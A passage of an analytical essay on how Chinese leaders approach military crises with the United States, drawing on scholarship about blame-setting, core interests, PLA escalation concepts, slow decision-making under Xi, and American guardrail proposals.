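Xi has repeatedly talked about crisis and opportunity, mostly in relation to the economy. In April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, he visited Zhejiang, a province that depends heavily on exports. "Once overcome, a crisis is an opportunity," he told officials there, according to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2021). In Chinese, the remark is a pun that splits *weiji* into its two syllables and uses *ji* to mean opportunity, although Mair may still be right about the history of the word.

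In May 2020, Xi spoke of developing new opportunities in the midst of crisis, in remarks later published as *Foster New Opportunities and Open Up New Horizons* (2023). He was discussing jobs, investment, farming and China's domestic market. He used similar language that year in a speech on long-term economic strategy, which the Washington think tank CSIS has translated. He also told the G20 countries to turn crisis into opportunity, referring to online shopping, telemedicine and the rest of the digital economy.

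The slogan has also appeared in coverage of foreign policy. *"Crisis" mentality infects China*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, discusses a broadcast caption that included the words "danger can turn into opportunity". The caption was about a meeting between the Chinese diplomat Wang Yi and Vladimir Putin, but it isn't clear that Wang used those words.

Xi's own remarks are about recovering from a disaster and coming out stronger. Politicians elsewhere often say similar things. Rahm Emanuel, Barack Obama's first chief of staff, said of the 2008 financial crash that you never want a serious crisis to go to waste. Reading Xi's words as a plan for a confrontation with the United States would be a mistake, but they don't show that he would pass up an advantage in one either.

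### American leaders have used crises too

The political scientist Thomas Christensen argues that President Truman used the Korean War to win public support for an ambitious foreign policy that his administration had developed in the late 1940s. The war helped him present the policy as a crusade against communism. Mao similarly hoped that tension over Kinmen would get people working for the Great Leap Forward.

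Mao created his crisis by ordering the shelling, while Truman took advantage of a war that others had started. Swaine finds little evidence that American leaders have deliberately created serious crises for gain. He adds that they probably find it harder than Chinese leaders to manipulate a crisis because of the law, Congress and public opinion.

Many Chinese analysts would dispute this. They believe that Washington has at times provoked or manipulated crises to preserve its dominance or test the resolve of other major powers. So some people in each country suspect the other's government of treating crises as opportunities.

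The popular claim that Beijing sees a crisis as an opportunity is therefore right about Mao, who started at least one crisis partly to gain from it. The evidence about later leaders is much weaker. Some Chinese military writers advise looking for advantage once a crisis has begun, and American officials should expect Beijing to try, as they would expect of most governments, including their own. But that gives them no reason to assume that Beijing wanted the crisis.

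## Why does Beijing settle blame and principle first?

When a crisis begins, Chinese leaders usually want to decide who caused it and what principle it involves before they discuss how to end it. Wu put this habit first on his list of Chinese traits, and simulations with Chinese players also suggest it. The habit comes partly from a Communist maxim about when fighting is justified and partly from domestic politics. It also takes time, because much has to happen inside the Chinese government before anyone there can answer an American call.

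### Just, advantageous, restrained

The maxim "just, advantageous, restrained" (*youli, youli, youjie*) comes from the war against Japan, when the Communists and Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists were allies but kept fighting each other. The Communists had to hit back at the Nationalists without wrecking an alliance they still needed. The first two words sound almost alike in Chinese but use different characters, one for reason and one for profit.

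Swaine sets out the three points as Mao used them. "Just" means fighting in self-defence, never attacking without provocation but always striking back when attacked. "Advantageous" means fighting only when sure of winning, unless holding back would lead to something worse. Leaders should also exploit divisions among their opponents and avoid goals beyond their strength. "Restrained" means stopping in time, without chasing a beaten enemy to total victory or escalating after driving off an attack. The common summary of Chinese behaviour, that Beijing stands on principle and looks for advantage, leaves out this restraint.

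The first word makes blame a practical question, because if China may use force only in reply, its leaders must decide who acted first before they can decide what they may do. In Swaine's account, China followed the maxim in Korea, in its 1962 war with India and in its 1979 war with Vietnam, each time in the same four stages. It responded diplomatically, then studied the situation and settled its bottom line for military action. Next it sent warnings and prepared its forces. When the opponent ignored the warnings, China attacked, usually according to its original plan.

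These wars also show how broadly Beijing can define self-defence. When Chinese troops invaded Vietnam in 1979, Beijing called the war a counter-attack in self-defence. Chinese officials and analysts have implied to Johnston that in a territorial dispute an adversary could fire the "first shot" merely by sending navy ships instead of coast guard ships.

Johnston therefore doubts that the maxim restrains China much. Like American talk of the United States as an exceptional nation, it may justify behaviour that breaks the rule it states. Or it may help leaders justify concessions. Once they have made enough demands to satisfy the public at home, they can give way and call it restraint. The Chinese scholar Wang Jisi offers some support for this second reading, writing in the Carnegie–CFISS book that the government used elements of the maxim to justify compromise in recent confrontations with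 the United States.

There is little evidence that the maxim restrains anyone, because historians have few cases in which Chinese leaders wanted to go further and held back because of it. One well-known case suggests that it can encourage risk instead. In 1969 Chinese troops attacked Soviet forces on the Ussuri River. Many American scholars think Mao took this enormous risk because he trusted the maxim to keep the fighting small. Moscow, however, considered a major strike on China, possibly a nuclear one. Mao may have sincerely intended to stop in time, but Soviet leaders had no way to know that.

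### Core interests and the exemption

Since about 2004, Beijing has called the matters on which it says it cannot compromise its "core interests". They include control of Xinjiang and Tibet, preventing Taiwan's legal independence and, more generally, China's political system, sovereignty, territorial integrity and sustainable development. Johnston compares the term to what Americans call vital interests.

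Wang Yong, a specialist at the PLA's National Defense University, wrote in 2005 that China cannot make concessions on national dignity, territorial integrity or national unity. In a 2011 book, Wang and his co-author Chen Senlin went further, arguing that once a crisis threatens core interests, the standard principles of crisis management no longer apply and China must use resolute methods, including military ones if necessary. But they said China should use force with enough restraint not to threaten the adversary's own core interests, so they would still follow one piece of advice from the eight principles, the warning against threatening the other side's core values.

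This exemption could cover most serious disputes with the United States, not just a few extreme cases, because national dignity can be interpreted broadly and other writers have longer lists. Yu Qiaohua, the crisis specialist at the same university, adds long-term national development, the stability of political power and ethnic unity, and writes that "sovereignty is more important than everything". A severe trade embargo, for example, might qualify as a threat to development.

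These writers are military academics, and their books do not bind China's leaders. Johnston cites a 2010 study from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a research institute, in which Chinese specialists accept that China may have to play down absolute sovereignty in crises that involve many countries and non-traditional threats, such as epidemics.

Still, the exemption gives leaders a reason to settle the principle early. If they classify a dispute as a threat to core interests, by Wang and Chen's argument they no longer have to escalate slowly or leave provocations unanswered. American officials would want to know how Beijing has classified a dispute, but Beijing may not have decided yet.

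### The moral upper hand

Several Chinese writers say that China's leaders need to appear just and moral, and they treat this image as a national interest in its own right. Johnston thinks this may explain why Beijing's language in a crisis is so moralistic. Chinese leaders also tend to want the other side to accept responsibility before they try to lower tension. They may ask for an apology or a symbolic concession, as they did in 1999 and 2001.

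According to the Quincy Institute, holding the moral high ground helps Chinese leaders seize the initiative, win support at home and abroad, and put the burden of calming the crisis on Washington. It could also help them justify using force later.

But the habit conflicts with the fourth of the eight principles, which advises leaders to avoid ideological positions that leave no room to bargain. The version that CFISS accepted in 2007 also warns against moralising conflicts of interest. Two governments can divide a fishing ground much more easily than the blame for a death when each insists that the other was wholly at fault. Johnston adds that leaders who believe in their own moral superiority may underestimate how threatening their actions look to others. They may also feel less urgency about ending the crisis.

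But a country can end a crisis by apologizing, without giving up territory or ships. How hard the apology is to make depends largely on whether Chinese leaders want a statement they can show to the public or a real admission of guilt.

Domestic opinion is a major reason Beijing settles blame first. According to the 2010 Shanghai study, China directs its crisis propaganda largely at its own population. Holliday, Logan and colleagues (2023), in *China's Military Decision-making in Times of Crisis and Conflict*, find that the Communist Party treats the political side of a crisis as central and has designed its procedures to manage the effects. Leaders look strong if they show that a foreign power is at fault, and they probably face fewer questions about their own mistakes. Swaine reports that they apparently fear a severe backlash if they suppress nationalist protests. Once they have told the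 public that Washington is guilty, they can't easily accept less than an admission of guilt.

Many Chinese scholars think this picture is out of date. They told Swaine and his colleagues that China's leaders had become less absolutist and more attentive to international law since the country opened up to the world. One participant at the 2004 meeting in Beijing said that moral principles still mattered greatly but did not "automatically outweigh other considerations". Swaine thinks the weight of these principles can vary greatly from one crisis to another. The more recent simulations suggest that blame still comes up early in the discussion, even if it does not decide everything that follows.

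### What Chinese leaders ask before they reply

The Quincy Institute has used its simulations to reconstruct the questions Chinese leaders probably ask first. They ask them to work out what the other side intends and to draw up principles for handling the crisis.

Suppose an American destroyer and a Chinese frigate collide at night near a reef that China claims, and two Chinese sailors die.

1. *Who is to blame?* The leaders would want to know which ship turned into the other. They might also ask what an American destroyer was doing near the reef at all, and if they think it had no right to be there, they may blame Washington whichever ship turned.
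2. *Was it plausibly an accident?* If it was, they can treat the collision largely as a matter of navigation and compensation. If it wasn't, they face a test of their resolve. The answer depends partly on how relations stood beforehand. Swaine describes a quasi-official label (*dingwei*) that Beijing gives to other powers, marking them as friendly, hostile or neutral. The label heavily influences what officials and advisers tell the leadership.
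3. *Where and when did it happen?* A collision close to Chinese territory looks worse than one far out at sea. It also looks worse during a Party congress, because Chinese leaders tend to think that opponents take advantage of sensitive moments at home.
4. *Is the other side's response excessive?* If Washington sends one ship to look for survivors, that may seem proportionate, but an aircraft carrier would not. The leaders would also check whether a third country, such as Japan, had done something nearby at about the same time, which might suggest a joint plan.
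5. *What should things look like afterwards?* They might accept a return to normal, or they might want American warships to stay farther from the reef in future.

Beijing's judgments about blame and principle affect who joins its discussions and how it approaches Washington. The Quincy Institute says Chinese leaders tend not to respond until they have agreed on how the crisis began, what position to take and what outcome they want.

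Any government would ask most of these questions. But Chinese leaders tend to want to know whether the collision was an accident before they talk to the Americans, even though asking them might be the quickest way to find out. Waiting makes more sense if they expect Washington to lie. If the collision was an accident, though, waiting cuts them off from the people who could best explain it.

The list comes mostly from simulations, so leaders in a real crisis may not follow its order. They might take up several questions at once, or start with the fifth if they already know what they want.

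### Who decides under Xi

In a crisis serious enough to reach him, Xi Jinping would make all the key decisions. He would consult the Politburo Standing Committee (the small group at the top of the Party), his personal advisers and senior military officers. The PLA provides intelligence and advice but does not have the final say.

The Central Foreign Affairs Commission, a Party body that Xi chairs, would probably take charge first. The head of its office is the senior civilian most likely to hear of the crisis early, and would probably decide whether to tell Xi. One well-informed Chinese contact told the Quincy Institute that Xi would probably become involved only if someone had died or shots had been fired, so the imagined collision would reach him, but a near miss might not.

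The Party also set up a National Security Commission in 2013. Chinese crisis specialists had wanted a body that could bring together military and civilian intelligence and prepare options for the leadership. They considered the existing National Security Leading Small Group, founded in 2000, slow and poor at coordination. But in mid-2015 Johnston's Chinese contacts said the new commission was still neither fully staffed nor working as a decision-making body. The Quincy Institute says the commission still does not act like the American National Security Council, which coordinates departments and gives the president options. The Chinese commission deals mainly with domestic security and the survival of the regime.

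### Why the first days are silent

After the collision, news would probably travel from the frigate to one of the PLA's five regional theatre commands, then to the military's Office of International Military Cooperation, and from there to the Foreign Affairs Commission. People at each stop have reasons to soften it. The Quincy Institute finds that lower-level officials and officers tend to delay or withhold bad news because they fear punishment or want to hide their mistakes.

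Suppose the frigate's captain caused the collision by turning too sharply. The captain might report that the Americans turned, and the theatre command might pass this on without checking. China's leaders would then get their first question, who was to blame, wrong. If they blamed Washington in public and learned the truth a day later, they would have to either withdraw the accusation, which would be embarrassing, or stand by a false story. PLA units have also made unauthorised or provocative manoeuvres, so the leaders may not know at first whether their own side was following orders.

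China's divided bureaucracy makes it harder to find out what happened. Military and civilian agencies collect intelligence separately, and Chinese specialists have accused the military of supplying self-serving reports and discounting what civilians say. The Foreign Ministry has no authority to direct the PLA, and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, does not take direction from the State Council, China's cabinet. In Johnston's account, these organisations can hardly work together without explicit instructions from the Politburo Standing Committee.

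Before the 2013 reform, Chinese specialists also complained that officials sent problems to top leaders without proposing options. The leaders then had to judge whether the information was reliable, argue about what was at stake, and come up with options themselves. Some specialists thought the resulting delay was dangerous because China would miss the chance to settle a crisis early through diplomacy, and the United States would have more time to intervene.

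Meanwhile, American officials would be calling the Foreign Ministry and the Defence Ministry. The Chinese officials they were calling would not yet know whether China was going to call the collision an accident or an attack. If they guessed and the leadership decided otherwise, they could damage their careers, so it would be much safer to say nothing or not pick up. American officials have tended to take such silence as hostility.

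Beijing may sometimes stay silent on purpose. In a territorial dispute, Johnston suggests, it might decline to open top-level contact with a country that has no claim, such as the United States in the South China Sea, to show that it considers American involvement illegitimate. It might also refuse to call first after a collision close to its coast, on the grounds that the foreign ship should not have been there. Chinese specialists disagree about whether this is wise. Other delays have more ordinary causes. When the aircraft collided in 2001, many senior leaders were in the countryside planting trees for a holiday.

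Some of this has improved. Insiders say that senior civilians can now probably watch live video from the scene of an incident, and that urgent intelligence can sometimes go directly to top leaders. The Quincy Institute also reports more emphasis on early contact at several levels and on standard procedures.

Xi's personal power could help or hurt in a crisis. The leaders between Deng Xiaoping and Xi looked for consensus, which was slow, and one dominant leader can settle an argument faster. Swaine notes that Mao could make compromises in a crisis that weaker leaders might have avoided for fear of their rivals. Xi might be able to do the same. But his purges and demands for loyalty may leave him with a small circle of advisers reluctant to contradict him. His subordinates may also refuse to present a concession in public. Beijing might therefore reply sooner than it did in 2001 but find its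 first answer harder to change.

### Prevention before management

Concern with blame also affects what Chinese officials want to discuss before a crisis, which helps explain why they resist talks that cover procedures but leave out American policy.

This view makes Beijing suspicious of American "guardrails", the procedures that Washington proposes to stop encounters from escalating. Holliday and colleagues report that Beijing thinks guardrails would legitimise the operations it wants to end, such as American military patrols near China. Negotiating how the patrols are conducted would imply accepting that they can continue. Washington would reply that its ships and aircraft have a right to be there because they operate in international waters and airspace.

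Beijing also distrusts Washington's motives. David Santoro, who heads the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, argues in the volume by Holliday and colleagues that Beijing thinks Washington proposes these arrangements mainly to weaken China and increase American power. When US Secretary of State Antony Blinken visited China in June 2023, Beijing rejected an offer to set up a direct military line.

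Chinese specialists also have a broader idea of prevention. Some told Johnston that combining prevention with management is characteristic of Chinese thinking. Their proposals often start with promoting economic development, stabilising weak states and building trust, and only then turn to hotlines and other procedures. They did not expect unofficial talks to resolve the disputes over Taiwan or the South China Sea, but they thought such talks could make a confrontation less likely.

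The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, from the PLA's National Defense University, treats crisis prevention and crisis handling as separate phases. For prevention, it recommends good relations with major powers, early warning, flexible plans and combat drills. China could do much of this without any change in American policy. The book also calls for mechanisms with countries whose interests conflict with China's, so a Chinese official who wanted a hotline could find support in the PLA's own teaching.

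Americans object to putting policy first mainly because settling policy takes too long. The two governments have argued about Taiwan for decades, and two of their ships could collide next week. China answers, also reasonably, that procedures alone would leave the cause of the next collision in place.

The Quincy Institute proposes holding the two discussions separately. Senior civilian and military officials would discuss broad strategy and the policies that lead to crises, while a lower-level group would work on controlling crises once they start. Some officials would belong to both groups. The institute expects this arrangement to be difficult and slow to set up. The arrangement would also fail if Beijing refused to let the lower group finish anything until the upper group had agreed.

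### Three ground rules

Chinese players in simulations have tried to settle principles directly with the Americans early in a crisis by proposing the three ground rules. All three would be hard to apply to the imagined collision.

The rule against benefiting at the other side's expense fits the old maxim's call for restraint better than its call for advantage. Each side could still accuse the other of breaking the rule. For example, if Washington asked Beijing to promise that Chinese ships would keep their distance, Washington would call the promise a safety measure, but Beijing might call it a benefit at China's expense.

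Beijing would struggle with the rule that each side should give full information and notice before it acts. After the collision, the Americans might give notice that a second ship was coming to search for survivors. Someone in Beijing would have to reply within hours, possibly before the leadership had decided whom to blame. In a simulation, Chinese players can propose the rule at the start because they are already talking to the Americans and don't need a bureaucracy's approval. Real officials might need days to get permission to suggest it.

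To apply the ban on lasting changes, the two sides would have to agree on what the situation was before the crisis. If Beijing regards regular American patrols near the reef as a recent change, it could cite the ban to ask Washington to stop them. Washington could cite the same ban to continue them.

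## Why do some Chinese strategists treat escalation as part of crisis management?

Some Chinese strategists think a government can raise tension in a crisis and still be managing it well. They call the outcome a success if China has protected or advanced its interests without a war, even if relations are still tense. Much of the advice in PLA texts on how to apply pressure is hard to reconcile with the eight principles.

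### Fighting without breaking

The usual phrase for this approach is "fighting without breaking" (*dou er bu po*), which means pressing a confrontation but stopping short of a rupture or war. In *Research on China's Behavior in International Military Security Crises*, Zhang Tuosheng lists it among the principles China's leaders adopted after the Cold War. He pairs it with advice to consider the whole relationship with the other country.

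Zhang distinguishes three ways of acting in a crisis. A government chooses military confrontation when it is determined to settle a conflict of interests by force, even if that means war. In crisis management, it defends its interests but also tries to control escalation, prevent fighting and gradually ease the crisis. In the third, mixed approach, it mainly manages the crisis but uses limited military confrontation to help.

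China combined fighting with crisis management during the Vietnam War. It sent troops to support North Vietnam, but in the first half of 1965 it also told Washington, through several channels, that it did not want a war with the United States. It warned that it would answer American moves in kind and that American forces must not cross the 17th parallel, the line between North and South Vietnam. The United States never launched a ground war against the North. Zhang thinks Washington noticed the messages, though they may not have been its only reason for holding back.

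Chen Xiancai, a political scientist at Xiamen University's Taiwan Research Institute, argues more strongly for escalation. "Crisis escalation is often the only way to effectively resolve a conflict," Chen wrote in 2018. The reasoning seems to be that a government has little incentive to change its policy while the dispute does it no harm, so its opponent has to make the dispute feel dangerous. Chen and Zhang both regard China's missile tests near Taiwan in 1995–96 as effective crisis management.

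*How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management*, by Hsiao, Cho and Wuthnow, discusses translations of Chen and Zhang. Amanda Hsiao, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, concludes that both want to protect or further China's interests without a military conflict, but not necessarily to de-escalate. This fits Chen better than Zhang, whose definition of crisis management includes gradually easing the crisis. Zhang also says that successful management usually just avoids the worst outcome and leaves the conflict of interests unresolved, whereas Chen expects escalation to help settle that conflict.

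Both definitions of success closely resemble the task George set leaders, so neither is uniquely Chinese. The disagreement is mostly about means, because in the eight principles escalation is chiefly a danger to limit, while Chen treats it as a tool.

The advice to keep the whole relationship in view should limit how far China goes. Chinese strategists connect it with the "overall situation" (*da ju*), meaning the Communist Party's general political and strategic goals, which should come before any narrower aim. If good relations with Washington are part of the overall situation, leaders have a reason to stop early. But Johnston points out that the idea can also make leaders more willing to take risks. If they think China gains in the long run by standing up to a stronger power, they may accept a military setback that would otherwise have deterred them.

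### War control

PLA authors write about "war control" (*zhanzheng kongzhi*) and seldom about "escalation control". War control is a broad term for preventing, limiting and steering a conflict from the first crisis to the end of a war.

*Managing Conflict* (Kaufman and Hartnett, 2016), a study for the American defence research organisation CNA, examines about two dozen Chinese texts on the subject, most of them published after 2008. Its sources include government defence white papers, the PLA's official encyclopedia, military textbooks, journal articles and the 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, by the PLA's Academy of Military Science. This is a different book from the National Defense University's *Science of Strategy*.

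Some Chinese strategists see the purpose of war control as keeping events from moving faster or becoming more violent than China can handle, so that China can still shape the outcome. This often requires restraint, but it can also require more force. In 2014, Wang Xixin, a lieutenant general and deputy commander of a military region, described three levels of military action. A country can first deter its opponent, then put forces into the disputed area or seize territory there, and finally strike to push the opponent back to negotiations.

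PLA texts arrange conflicts on a scale that runs from crisis through military crisis, armed conflict and local war to total war. The main aim before a war is to prevent it, and once it begins the aim is to win with few losses. Some texts call the middle of the scale "quasi-war", a state in which armed forces confront each other and may even fight, but neither country considers itself at war.

Kaufman and Hartnett consider this middle stage the most dangerous. A military in a quasi-war tries both to prevent a war and to prepare for one, and outsiders may not be able to tell which it is doing. For example, a 2009 book by Liu Xiaoli, a PLA senior colonel, describes a Chinese naval vessel firing warning shots, and even "damaging shots", at a foreign ship as a form of deterrence, but the foreign captain would not know that the shots were meant as something less than war.

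War control is consistent with some of the eight principles. PLA authors insist that political goals come before military ones and that a local war should have limited aims. It is weaker on unintended consequences, because leaders who use force in a controlled way have to predict how the other side will respond, and the other side may not recognise the limits they have in mind.

Some PLA officers are confident they can exercise this kind of control. Lieutenant General Liu Shenyang traced the idea to control theory, the branch of engineering used to design thermostats and autopilots. Three officers at an army command academy argued in 2010 that better reconnaissance, faster command systems and precision weapons made wars easier to control. But they also thought uncertainty was increasing, because modern wars involve more forces and a more complex battlefield.

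In *War Control*, a study for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Laird (2017) objects that an adversary is made up of people who make their own choices. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees because a room doesn't make choices. Laird worries that leaders who believe in precise control will assume that their signals are clear and that, if a crisis gets worse, their own actions cannot be the cause. He adds that some American enthusiasts for military technology have made much the same mistake.

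### Creating momentum

The aim of the PLA's idea of "creating inexorable momentum" (*zaoshi*) is to convince an adversary that China will certainly use decisive force unless the adversary backs down. China is supposed to do this by showing that it is willing to keep escalating. If this works, the adversary gives way and China never has to carry out the threat.

The 2015 edition of the National Defense University's *Science of Strategy* lists eight ways to signal this. Johnston gives them in order, from mildest to strongest:

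1. Say publicly that China is willing to use force.
2. Raise the readiness of weapons.
3. Display strength in publicised exercises.
4. Redeploy forces.
5. Raise the alert level of the armed forces.
6. Attack the adversary's information systems, including by cyber attack.
7. Test weapons and actively disrupt the adversary's military movements.
8. Carry out limited attacks as a warning.

Suppose that after the imagined collision between the American destroyer and the Chinese frigate, Beijing demands that American warships leave the area and Washington refuses. Beijing could then issue a warning, prepare its missiles, televise an exercise and move more ships nearby. American officials would worry, but governments often take such steps without going to war.

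Raising the alert level would worry American commanders more, because it shortens the time between an order to attack and the attack. If Beijing then disabled American military networks, commanders could lose track of Chinese forces just as those forces became ready to fight. Disrupting the movement of American ships and aircraft would slow reinforcements, and a limited attack could kill people. A country that had decided to start a war might well take the same steps. Johnston therefore expects an adversary to see the fifth step and those above it as a dramatic change in China's policy and restraint.

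Cyber attacks are especially easy to misread. PLA planners want to use them early in a war to confuse the enemy and disrupt its command, so Americans who discovered one during a crisis might conclude that a larger attack was coming. Yet some PLA texts describe operations in cyberspace and space as less escalatory than conventional fighting. Laird found the 2015 list very similar to PLA lists from 2001 and 2004, except that the newer one includes attacks on information systems.

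According to Johnston, PLA cyber specialists also tend to think it is very difficult for a victim to identify an attacker, while many American specialists are more confident that it can be done. Chinese commanders might therefore risk an attack because they expect nobody to trace it. The Americans might retaliate because they are sure they have traced an attack, even though a third country was responsible.

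The upper steps also reflect an argument about conventional weapons. Chen Zhou, a strategist at the Academy of Military Science, argues that precise conventional missiles can now provide some of the deterrence that only nuclear weapons once provided. People fear nuclear weapons even if nobody uses them, but Chen thinks a country has to demonstrate what its conventional weapons can do before an adversary will take them seriously.

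Creating momentum conflicts most directly with the principle against extreme pressure and ultimatums, because it depends on convincing the adversary that it must retreat. The listed steps are easier to reconcile with the advice to escalate slowly, since Beijing could stop at any step and wait for a reply, but Chinese leaders would have to accept that a pause might weaken the impression of momentum.

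### Acting before it is too late

Johnston finds some evidence that Chinese leaders have used force because they thought conditions were about to get worse. According to a Chinese saying, it is better to fight early than late (*wan da bu ru zao da*). On this view, even a fairly weak China can benefit from using force early, because doing so can change the political situation before its opponents become stronger or better organised.

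Leaders who think their opportunity will soon disappear have a strong reason not to wait for a reply. This conflicts with the advice to escalate slowly and leave some provocations unanswered.

The three officers at the army academy, writing about the start of a war, recommended attacking while an enemy was still assembling its forces. In the collision example, American commanders might respond to a Chinese alert by bringing in more ships and aircraft as a precaution. But Chinese officers who had learned this advice could see a brief chance to strike before the reinforcements arrived.

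PLA authors also advise caution. Kaufman and Hartnett found that these authors consistently recommend delaying a war until a country is ready to seize the initiative and win. They also stress political stability and the flexibility to respond without unnecessary escalation. This advice could persuade Chinese leaders to wait, provided they think they can choose when to fight. The texts contain little about a war that China did not plan to enter.

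Johnston says there have been too few cases since Mao's death to tell how much the older thinking still matters. American doctrine also values seizing the initiative, so both sides face a tension between military speed and diplomacy.

### Uncertainty as a deterrent

Some PLA writing on deterrence recommends confusing or tricking the adversary, at least at first, because an adversary unsure what China can or will do may be more cautious. Some crisis specialists also suggest sending a deliberately ambiguous signal to learn the other side's bottom line from its reaction.

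In 2013, Zhao Ziyu and Zhao Jingfang of the National Defense University went further, arguing that a country might use limited military action to find its opponent's bottom line. Kaufman and Hartnett note that the two scholars did not discuss whether the opponent might see this as escalation. An American commander whose aircraft came under fire would have to decide whether China was testing U.S. limits or starting a war.

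This idea conflicts with the principle of sending clear, specific signals. A National Defense University study tries to combine the two by advising leaders to generally hide their intentions, but to correct any misunderstanding by an adversary that hurts China. Johnston thinks PLA writings do not explain when to be clear or vague, so foreigners have trouble interpreting Chinese signals.

Laird is less troubled by ambiguity itself, since careful ambiguity can help a government look both willing to negotiate and ready to escalate. Zhao and Zhao also want to keep several official and private channels open, and they say communication has to be transparent to some extent. It is hard to judge how much the other side needs to know. In 1965 China stated its limits in Vietnam rather than leave Washington guessing.

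### Why a weaker country may take more risks

When Johnston wrote in 2016, many Chinese crisis specialists still assumed that China was weaker than the United States, and concluded that it had to compensate by showing more resolve. They also favoured "asymmetrical transparency", in which the weaker country reveals less about its forces so that the stronger one overestimates them.

Some Chinese strategists argue that the weaker side should be less bound by the principles of crisis management because it needs more room to manoeuvre. They add that its threats are easier to understand because it cannot credibly threaten to defeat the stronger side. It therefore makes a narrower range of threats, and the stronger side should be able to tell that the weaker side's aims are limited.

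This argument makes it harder to follow the principles of restraint and of thinking through unintended consequences, because leaders who believe that everyone can see how limited their aims are may not notice that they are frightening people. It is also hard to combine with asymmetrical transparency, because if China wants Washington to overestimate its forces, it cannot also count on Washington to know that its threats are modest.

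This reasoning could apply less as China grows more powerful, because its leaders would have less need to compensate for weakness. They might feel able to make concessions without looking weak. But they might also become more confident of winning if a confrontation escalated, and take risks for that reason instead.

### Do PLA authors recognise the danger?

Kaufman and Hartnett found some awareness among Chinese strategists that a crisis can get out of control. The 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* says that a mishandled crisis can grow into a serious conflict. Lin Yi, who was affiliated with the PLA's General Staff Department, wrote in 2012 that military crises are often accidental.

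A 2011 teaching text from the National Defense University, edited by Xu Hui, lists responses that could make a crisis worse, including exercises, troop movements, putting units into an attack posture, and not responding at all. Other PLA texts recommend some of these military steps as deterrence, mostly without mentioning that they could escalate a crisis.

PLA authors rarely apply the general warning to China itself. Kaufman and Hartnett found almost no discussion of how a foreign government might misread Chinese actions in a quasi-war. They could not tell whether the PLA authors thought China's conduct might cause accidental or unintended escalation.

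Laird goes further, saying that PLA texts do not acknowledge accidental or unintended escalation at all. Kaufman and Hartnett are probably more reliable on this point, because they examined a wider range of texts, while Laird does not read Chinese and relied on translations. Laird used the 2013 *Science of Military Strategy*, articles from the journal *China Military Science*, an encyclopedia of China's missile forces and the 2015 defence white paper. The two studies are not independent, because they share several of these texts and Laird drew on Kaufman and Hartnett's work.

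They do agree that PLA authors pay too little attention to how their own methods could frighten an adversary. Laird's examples are the emphasis on seizing the initiative, the idea of momentum, and early attacks in space and cyberspace. Laird also points to a passage in the 2013 book which says that China could protect its forces by launching nuclear missiles after detecting an enemy's launch but before the enemy's warheads arrive. The passage does not discuss the danger of a false alarm.

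If a published PLA book doesn't discuss a problem, that is weak evidence that nobody has thought about it, because PLA authors may not want to reveal doubts or vulnerabilities to foreign readers. Laird cites the American defence scholars David Gompert and Phillip Saunders, who argue that Chinese writers avoid discussing the dangers of escalation in space and cyberspace partly because they do not want to relieve American fears of a conflict there.

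We also don't know how closely the PLA's plans follow its books. Kaufman and Hartnett caution that the texts are mostly abstract and seldom mention the PLA by name. Both studies rely mainly on texts from 2015 or earlier, which are good evidence of what PLA institutions were publishing and teaching about a decade ago but weaker evidence of what Chinese commanders would do now.

### Chinese arguments for caution

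Some specialists who discuss controlled force also worry about it. Yu Qiaohua, of the National Defense University, writes that blockades, quarantines and even attacks can be useful in a crisis if leaders observe limits (*du*) and keep their political purpose in mind. But Yu warns that a country that uses force to bargain can lock itself into a cycle of escalation. Each side may think it is taking one last limited step, then find that it has to respond to the other side's.

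Xu Hui makes a similar argument about coercive diplomacy. Xu lists tactics such as limited probes, tit-for-tat retaliation and presenting the other side with a fait accompli, but says they succeed only in quite limited conditions. Xu warns that in a crisis people may act irrationally, information may be wrong and circumstances can change quickly. An officer could treat the list as a set of options and overlook these warnings.

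The specialists at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies are even more doubtful about using force against the United States. Johnston reports that they think China cannot rely on force as a first resort in a crisis with Washington, because the United States has more military power. They think this is true even over Taiwan, where they believe China cares more about the outcome than the United States does. Writers who want China to show more resolve also believe that China is weaker, but they draw the opposite conclusion.

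Other Chinese authors recommend talking. A National Defense University study found that direct communication between top leaders restrains escalation more effectively than military deterrence or economic sanctions alone. Zhao and Zhao, who advise probing an opponent's limits, also warn against treating an isolated incident as part of a premeditated plan. In the collision example, that would mean checking, before preparing for an attack, whether the American captain had made a mistake.

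Zhang reports that in the ten years before 2011, China had begun to send warnings more through diplomacy and less through military action. It was also paying more attention to international law, confidence-building with other countries and compromise. Hsiao thinks this trend may not last, because decision-making in Beijing has become less collective and China's international environment less calm.

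China's leaders also have a domestic reason to avoid war. PLA texts repeatedly say that an uncontrolled conflict could derail the country's development. Laird adds that economic disruption could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. He contrasts this with American strategists' fear that a crisis could end in nuclear war. The contrast is only partial, since the 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* also says that the destructive power of nuclear weapons forces countries to limit their aims.

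Nobody outside the leadership knows how much influence the cautious specialists have. In the commentary with Hsiao and Cho, Joel Wuthnow, a researcher at the US National Defense University, doubts that civilian scholars such as Zhang speak for top PLA officers. The same doubt applies to Chen's case for escalation, since Chen is also a civilian. Yu and Xu work at the PLA's own university, so officers are more likely to have read their warnings and their advice on how to use force.

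## What does Washington expect of crisis management, and does it keep to it?

American officials expect crisis management to rely on procedures, such as answering hotlines, following rules that keep ships apart and holding regular talks between the two militaries. When a crisis starts, they want to speak to Beijing quickly and, if possible, at the highest level. But American presidents have also moved warships and made threats during crises, and some Chinese scholars think Washington manages crises to get its way.

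### Borrowing from the Cold War

The procedures come from Washington's dealings with the Soviet Union. The two governments set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1972 on rules for encounters between their navies. The rules barred crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and officers from both countries met every year to review how the rules were working.

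According to Hsiao, Washington has used the same approach with China since the 1990s, and has had some success in establishing hotlines, maritime rules and defence talks. Hsiao compares these measures to circuit-breakers. They either let decision-makers talk in time or limit what their ships and aircraft may do.

"Guardrails" is a more recent name for the same idea. David Santoro of the Pacific Forum, writing in Asia Times, says the American proposals build on arrangements from the 2000s and 2010s. American officials wanted guardrails for their own sake, but also hoped they would lead to arms control, as crisis agreements with Moscow had. Beijing has refused to join arms control talks with the United States and Russia. Chinese officials who don't want limits on China's nuclear forces therefore have reason to be wary of a hotline that Americans see as a first step towards such limits.

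### What the devices would do after a collision

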